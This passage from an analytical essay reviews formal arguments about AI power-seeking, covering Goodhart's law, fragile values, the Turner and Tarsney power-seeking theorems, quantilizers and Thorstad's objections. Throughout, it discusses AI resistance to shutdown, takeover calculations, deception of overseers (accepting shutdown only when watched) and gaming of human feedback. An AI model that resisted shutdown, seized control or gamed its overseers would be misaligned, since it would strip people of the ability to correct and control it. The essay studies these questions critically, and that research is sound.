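The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next. That is a very strong assumption, since people and neural networks both generalize from examples. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the amount of information needed would still be impractically large. But the extension still assumes that the values of different groups are independent, so the theorem doesn't show how much a system could infer from ordinary training data.

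They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information about what people want, however small, there is some objective and some level of optimization pressure that together make people better off than they were. So an AI can be useful at moderate pressure even if it would be catastrophic in the limit. The theorem doesn't give developers a way to find that level.

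### Slightly different values

Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile. In his example, a superintelligence with nearly the right values but no dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith calls a form of Goodhart's law the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this. In familiar situations, a slightly wrong utility function ranks options much as the right one does. But a powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, where the two functions may no longer be correlated. The option that scores highest on the wrong function would then be no better, on average, than a random arrangement of matter.

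Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. Even a breakdown may not be enough to establish fragility. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the goal and the errors are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the errors, the correlation among the top-scoring options shrinks to zero while the average value of the goal keeps growing. The argument for fragility therefore also needs a reason to expect errors of a kind that cause damage.

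Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to humans as well as AI. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would eliminate nearly all value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care mainly about preventing suffering, might prefer an empty universe. If any small difference in values is fatal, most people would find one another's ideal futures worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be much better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, values can differ somewhat without disaster, and the question is whether an AI's values would differ too much.

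Fragility also affects whether an AI would try to take over. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values a future run by humans at 99, it will try only if its chance of success is above 99%. If its values are so different that it values that future at only 1, a chance above 1% is enough. An AI that was almost certain to succeed might take over in either case, so the argument that a sufficiently powerful AI would take over doesn't depend on fragility.

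### Can a model test the argument?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the claim that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They call it the weak version of their law because it is only about the limit and doesn't say how much optimization would be dangerous. The argument they examine assumes an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization and has four steps:

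1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An agent with a misspecified goal has reason to disrupt its environment, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. They would also object, so the agent might kill them first.
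4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent. It could act through people and institutions, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

A mathematical model can test this argument only if it includes the features the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues use the analogy of a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle that dispute, however precise it is. Similarly, a model of extinction needs a world that the agent can take apart, an outcome that represents everyone dying, and at least one way for the agent to get around restrictions. It also can't treat human concerns as basic ingredients, for example by giving the agent buttons marked "help" and "harm".

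A rigorous proof also requires that experts can work out nearly optimal strategies in the model, which gets harder with every feature that makes the model more realistic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is simple enough for proofs, but it treats community well-being as a basic quantity and gives the robot no restrictions to get around. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind extinction risk, whether or not the risk is real.

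Researchers can still test parts of the argument. Gao's experiments provide evidence about what happens when a proxy is wrong, and evaluators have seen models cheat to get around obstacles. But evidence for each step separately doesn't show that all four steps would hold for the same system. The lack of a good model also isn't evidence that the argument is right.

### An unknown breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. A trained model never satisfies its objective exactly, because its capacity, its data and the search for good settings are all limited, and the objective itself doesn't fully match what the developers want. Whether these gaps are harmless depends on how likely very large gaps are, which nobody can measure without a formal description of the true goal.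 The paper calls the strong Goodhart's law, under which optimization past some point does harm, a plausible default, since a gap can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open. It concludes that developers can't locate that point in advance, and that crossing it could mean permanently losing control.

This doesn't prove that strong optimization will do harm, since an unknown tail may not be heavy. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, or restricting model capacity, but developers who can't locate the breaking point can't show that either measure keeps optimization below it. The paper's case is strongest where a mistake would be permanent, because developers could otherwise find the peak by going slightly past it and turning back.

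Knowing the limit doesn't tell a developer whether a little more optimization will increase the true reward. Suppose a system is at d = 4 and its true reward follows the formula for best-of-n, with a = 1. The reward eventually falls without limit for any positive b. If b is 0.1, moving to d = 5 raises the reward from 2.4 to 2.5, but if b is 0.2, it lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0. The developer has to measure how the reward is changing near d = 4 to decide whether to continue.

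Neth suggests, roughly, stopping as soon as things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. Gao and colleagues could see exactly when the true reward began to fall because they had a second model to measure it. Developers usually have only human judgments, which a system can learn to exploit. In one earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Developers who relied on such feedback could see steady improvement long after the real results started to decline. Neth also notes that stopping works only if the AI lets people switch it off.

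## Which conclusions survive weaker assumptions about the agent

Defenders can also argue without assuming that AI systems are close to perfect maximizers. They can weaken the assumptions about the agent one at a time and check which conclusions still follow. If agents that make mistakes, settle for good-enough outcomes or learn their goals in training also resist shutdown, it matters less how close they are to the ideal.

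### Agreement among false models

The biologist Richard Levins defended this method, robustness analysis, in 1966. Every model of a population contains falsehoods, so he proposed comparing models with different falsehoods and trusting the results they share. He called such a result "a robust theorem that is relatively free of the details of the model", as Rice (2018) notes in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. Some philosophers of economics argue similarly that self-interest isn't essential to a model if replacing it with another assumption about behavior gives the same results.

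A standard example concerns fishing. In the simplest model of predators and prey, their average numbers are

predators = r/a and prey = m/b,

where r is how fast prey multiply when nothing eats them, m is how fast predators die when they have no food, and a and b measure how much each meeting hurts the prey and helps the predators. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, the sea holds 100 predators and 500 prey. Fishing that removes both kinds at a rate of 0.1 lowers r to 0.9 and raises m to 0.6, which leaves 90 predators and 600 prey. Fishing therefore shifts the balance toward the prey. If we add a limit on how many prey the sea can feed, the numbers change but the shift remains.

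The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments and measurements, and warned that methods that look independent may share a hidden flaw. In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a similar objection to Levins, arguing that if all the models are false, they may agree only because they share a false assumption. Ten fishing models that assume predators eat only one kind of prey could agree and still be wrong about a sea where the predators have other food.

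Weisberg's version of robustness analysis partly answers this. Researchers identify the structure that the agreeing models share and conclude that the result follows if that structure is present and nothing interferes. They then check separately whether the real system has the structure. But Knuuttila and Morgan found that some false assumptions are hard to replace. Rice gives the example of physicists' standard treatment of boiling and freezing, which assumes infinitely many particles. Without that assumption, the mathematics doesn't produce a sharp change.

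### Counting options

Turner and colleagues proved theorems about optimal policies, although Turner no longer thinks optimal policies are a good model of trained systems. Suppose a robot in a hallway can shut down, enter the kitchen or enter the workshop, and can't come back. The kitchen offers two jobs and the workshop three. The robot does whichever job it picks forever, so there are six possible endings, counting shutdown. Its only objective is to maximize its average reward in the long run.

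We can assign six different rewards to the six endings in 720 ways. The table shows how many of these assignments make each first move best.

| First move | Endings it allows | Assignments that favor it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 240 | 0.67 |
| Workshop | 3 | 360 | 0.75 |

The pattern can also be shown without counting. If an assignment gives shutdown the highest reward, swapping that reward with the reward of any one of the five jobs makes staying on better for the robot. Each of the five swaps gives a different assignment, and no two starting assignments lead to the same one. So for every assignment that favors shutdown, at least five favor staying on. Turner and colleagues proved only that staying on is better at least as often as shutting down. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022)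 proved that the margin grows with the number of options.

The last column uses Turner and colleagues' definition of power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. If each ending's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of n endings is worth n/(n + 1) on average. More popular states usually have more power, but not always. Because power is an average, a state can be powerful if it offers much more reward under a few reward functions, even if going elsewhere is better under most of them.

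The count also applies to endings other than shutdown. Washing dishes forever is one of the six, so some other ending ranks highest in 600 of the 720 assignments. The same argument gives a robot a reason not to break a vase, because the break can't be undone. The theorems establish a tendency to avoid any particular dead end, which usually includes shutdown.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They also say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why such policies disempower others.

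### Agents that don't choose the best option

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. In their main example, Pac-Man can die immediately, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The table compares five ways of choosing.

| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Equal | Death likelier | Average chance of surviving |
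|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Take the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Usually take a better outcome, with some noise | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Take any outcome worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Ignore utility and choose at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

This robustness is less impressive than it looks, because the last column has to be the same for every rule. Across the six arrangements, each outcome has each utility equally often, so any rule that depends only on utility chooses each outcome a third of the time on average. Pac-Man survives in two of the three outcomes, so even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives in four of the six cases, and an agent that wants nothing at all has the same 67% survival rate.

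The rules agree because they all depend on the assumption that every outcome is equally likely to get any given utility, which is the situation Orzack and Sober warned about. Defenders can therefore give up optimality almost without weakening the theorem, but they still have to justify the way it counts goals.

Turner and Tadepalli trace their result to retargetability. A way of choosing is retargetable if, whenever a goal leads to death, some rearrangement of that goal leads to survival. An agent that dies whatever its goal is isn't retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player looks for treasure in a temple full of traps. The learning algorithm DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no change to the reward for treasure could have made it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that searches much more thoroughly, could be redirected to many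 more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since people value an algorithm they can train for many tasks.

That seems plausible, but it means only that developers could direct a capable system toward many goals, including dangerous ones. We can't infer from it which goals they will choose or which ones the system will learn.

The result can also reverse if goals concern actions instead of outcomes. In the first room, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If every move except down were fatal and we assigned rewards at random to the later screens the player could reach, most assignments would favor going down, because a surviving player can reach far more screens. If we instead assigned rewards at random to the five moves, four-fifths of the assignments would favor a fatal one. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that agents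 with goals about actions are less worrying, but they expect them to be less useful too.

They also make a conjecture that bears directly on the limiting-case defense. If a series of decision rules gets ever closer to one that tends to avoid shutdown, they expect that, under mild conditions, every rule past some point in the series also tends to avoid it. If they are right, the limit is regular for this property, but the property is still a count over goals and doesn't predict what one agent will do.

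### Goals that fit the training

Because developers don't choose goals at random, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those for which its behavior in training was the best possible. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

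Krakovna and Kramar put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. From there it can't reach any state it met in training, so swapping the rewards of two states it can reach gives another goal that fits the training equally well. The same argument as in the robot's hallway therefore applies.

They also assume that the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. A state counts in favor of staying on if its expected number of visits is greater than 1, after multiplying each visit by a discount γ for every step of delay. If the agent can visit a state every 10 steps, the total is

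γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + … = γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰).

This is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9 and 1.57 when γ is 0.95, so the state counts only for the more patient agent. If n states count, at least n out of every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90% of goals.

The theorem assumes that training restricts what the agent wants in familiar situations but leaves its goal in the new one as random as before. The CoinRun agent, however, extended a pattern from training and kept running to the end after the coin moved. If it had learned a randomly chosen goal that fit its training, it could have wanted almost anything at that point. An agent that has accepted shutdown in a thousand offices might likewise accept it in a factory. It might also have learned to accept shutdown only when someone is watching, and counting goals can't rule that out.

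The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for shutting down and −2 each time it does a job, which it would do ten times. Shutting down is better, with a total of −1 compared with −20. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is still better, at −2 compared with −10. An agent that gets negative rewards for continuing to run can therefore prefer shutdown under both assignments. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among those they would like others to relax, along with the random choice of goal and the complete break between training and the new situation.

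### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a fixed standard. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't find the best option. In the opening shutdown example, accepting shutdown yielded 100 paperclips and resisting yielded 6,000 on average. A satisficer that wants at least 100 could do either. If it picks at random between these two plans, it resists half the time. If there are nine acceptable ways to resist and one way to accept shutdown, it resists 90% of the time. Developers could have it choose the least disruptive acceptable plan, but they would need a good definition of disruption.

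Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, designed the quantilizer as a more careful alternative to the maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, whose goal gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the probabilities of the actions a human trader might take. It ranks those actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities.

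No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. So for any harm, including one that nobody thought to mention,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution,

as long as costs are never negative. If the trader would cause a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because it will certainly choose the action that causes a crash if that action makes the most money.

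The bound is less reassuring over many decisions. In 10,000 independent decisions, the human trader has a 1% chance of causing a crash, but the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63%. The bound also weakens as the quantilizer is made more useful. To reliably find a plan that people would think of once in a million tries, the quantilizer needs a q of around one in a million, and the bound then allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain. As q shrinks further, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer that can choose only among things people might do.

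Best-of-n selection, which Gao and colleagues studied in language models, similarly guarantees that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before. With n = 60,000, the largest value they tried, a one-in-a-million answer could have a 6% chance of being selected.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that their result also holds for quantilizers, but only when the base distribution is uniform over the possible outcomes. In the robot's hallway, that distribution gives the robot a five-sixths probability of staying on. If the base distribution instead matches the behavior of an employee who would resist a shutdown order once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 resists at most once in 10,000. Giving up maximization therefore doesn't remove the tendency to avoid shutdown unless the agent also draws its candidate actions from a source that rarely resists shutdown.

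In practice, a developer would have to learn the base distribution from data. If the learned distribution put the employee's chance of resisting too high, at 1 in 1,000, the same quantilizer could resist 10% of the time. Language models get many of their habits from people, which is a reason for some optimism about systems that stay close to imitation. Reinforcement learning that moves a model far from imitation provides no such bound.

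### Five objections to the theorems

Thorstad thinks the theorems don't show that AI would seek permanent control over humanity. He raises five challenges:

1. Premise shifting: the theorems prove something else, such as that agents keep their options open.
2. The wise fool: they treat an agent as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to think about reasons not to.
3. Designer neutrality: they assume almost nothing about what developers will do.
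4. Threat durability: some of the dangers they identify have easy fixes.
5. Amorality: their agents lack moral understanding or motivation.

Premise shifting is probably the most damaging, and Turner and colleagues largely concede it.

 

Designer neutrality is easiest to see in a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad discusses. The model's universe is divided into regions made of bits, and people live in one of them. The agent can use up an ordered bit in one region to order a bit in another. If it values each bit at 1 in the human region and 2 elsewhere, it gains 1 from every transfer out of the human region, so it strips that region. If it values bits in the human region at 3, it moves resources there instead. Thorstad points out that developers would presumably choose the higher value.

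Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that even an agent that values the human region most would rearrange it to suit its own preferences, and people probably wouldn't like the result. Thorstad replies that this depends on how far an AI's preferences would differ from ours, which the theorems don't address. Both points seem right. The model shows that caring about a place differs from caring about the people in it, but we can't use it to determine whether developers will manage to make an AI care about the people.

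As a possible easy fix, Thorstad suggests multiplying an action's value by the estimated probability that people would not judge it catastrophic. In the opening example, if that probability is 1% for resisting and nearly 100% for accepting, resisting is worth 60 paperclips and the agent accepts shutdown. But if the agent mistakenly estimates 2% for resisting, that option is worth 120 paperclips and the agent chooses it. A maximizer would favor actions whose probability it had overestimated, so this fix has the same weakness as any flawed objective.

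Thorstad's objection about amorality also applies to counting arguments. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favor something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person not to help. Defenders can reply, citing the orthogonality thesis, that an AI may understand morality without caring about it. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, but he thinks defenders have to argue that an AI will lack the motivation.

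None of this refutes the informal argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which doesn't depend on counting goals. Power helps with most objectives, so an AI that plans and has a problematic objective will by default have some incentive to seek power. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that developers could train this tendency away without much difficulty, since they would be deliberately trying to remove it and human evolution involved no such effort.

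### What random desires favor

Some philosophers have asked how agents with random desires would choose, without relying on the states of a reinforcement learning problem. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rational agents with random desires would still be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and preserve their desires. Thorstad reports that such agents would also tend to preserve their options.

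A small example shows how a bias against chance can arise. Suppose an agent chooses between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and each outcome is equally likely to have any utility from 0 to 1. The coin toss's expected utility is the average of two utilities, so it is rarely close to 1. The coin toss is the best option about 29% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. With nine certain outcomes and one coin toss, the coin toss is best only 3.6% of the time, compared with 10%.

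These biases don't directly imply a takeover. Gallow doubts that disempowering people would preserve an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer other agents to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means to promote a goal and whether existing accounts of promotion can support Bostrom's argument.

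Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of what AI systems want, and that defenders can get stronger conclusions by assuming more about the systems' circumstances. If people constantly destroy AI systems, replace them and frustrate their goals, a desire for self-preservation is more likely to end in catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to strengthen the argument, but it makes the conclusion depend on how people treat AI, which people can change.

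Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers the most general defense. He replaces states with lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and says that an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of them. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utilities are random, with no outcome favored in advance. He then proves results for several meanings of "wider":

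- If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it.
- If it offers a wider range only after we relabel the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it. It is strictly more likely to if the relabeled range also extends in every direction.

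Survival roughly fits the first description. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing. Tarsney admits that this takes some idealization, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities. For example, an agent that resists shutdown may permanently lose its operators' trust.

He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any outcome, which leaves the others with a chance of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any outcome's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position, but has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that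 cares about only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second, so which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants.

This matters less if an agent could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximizer would find that attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt required giving up too much. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence if even the strongest agents can't get close to that much control.

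An agent can also have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with anything one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power does limit another's, but Tarsney leaves open when it becomes rational for an agent to disempower the others.

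Tarsney's framework still assumes expected utility maximization, though he doubts the usual arguments that optimized agents must become expected utility maximizers. It also sets aside what developers do to an agent's goals. He argues that under complete ignorance, an agent is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so these attitudes needn't remove the overall tendency to seek power. Developers who train an aversion to seizing power are trying to change those odds. Tarsney argues that they would need to be very confident of success before deploying a highly capable system, since even a 50% chance that it seeks power would be alarming.

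### Options, shutdown and control

An incentive to keep options open survives most of these changes, but it is also the least worrying conclusion. People save money and try not to ruin relationships they may need later, without threatening anyone. Resistance to shutdown also requires that the agent care about what happens afterward, expect to do better by staying on, and have learned nothing in training that outweighs the difference. None of the theorems implies that the agent would seize control of the world. An argument for that conclusion also has to show that the agent could plausibly succeed, that it would gain a lot compared with leaving people in charge, and that it has no objection to taking power from them strong enough to stop it.

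| Assumption | Relaxation | What still follows | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses optimally | It chooses noisily, settles for less or picks at random | Over all arrangements of a goal, it tends to keep options open and avoid shutdown | That a particular agent resists shutdown because of what it wants |
| Its goal is random | Its goal is random among those that fit its training | It tends to avoid shutdown in situations completely unlike training | Resistance where lessons from training carry over, or where running is costly |
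| It maximizes | It samples from the top fraction of what people would do | A limited chance of resisting shutdown or seizing control | That it will usually do either |
| Its goals concern outcomes | Its goals concern its own actions | A tendency to take whichever kind of action is more numerous | A general incentive to keep options open or survive |
| Its options are states to count | Its options are ranges of lotteries | It tends to keep options open, and near-absolute power tempts most maximizers | A ranking by power that predicts every choice |
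| Developers have no influence on its goals | Developers train it to accept shutdown and respect human control | Options remain useful for many goals | Resistance or seizing control, unless the training fails |
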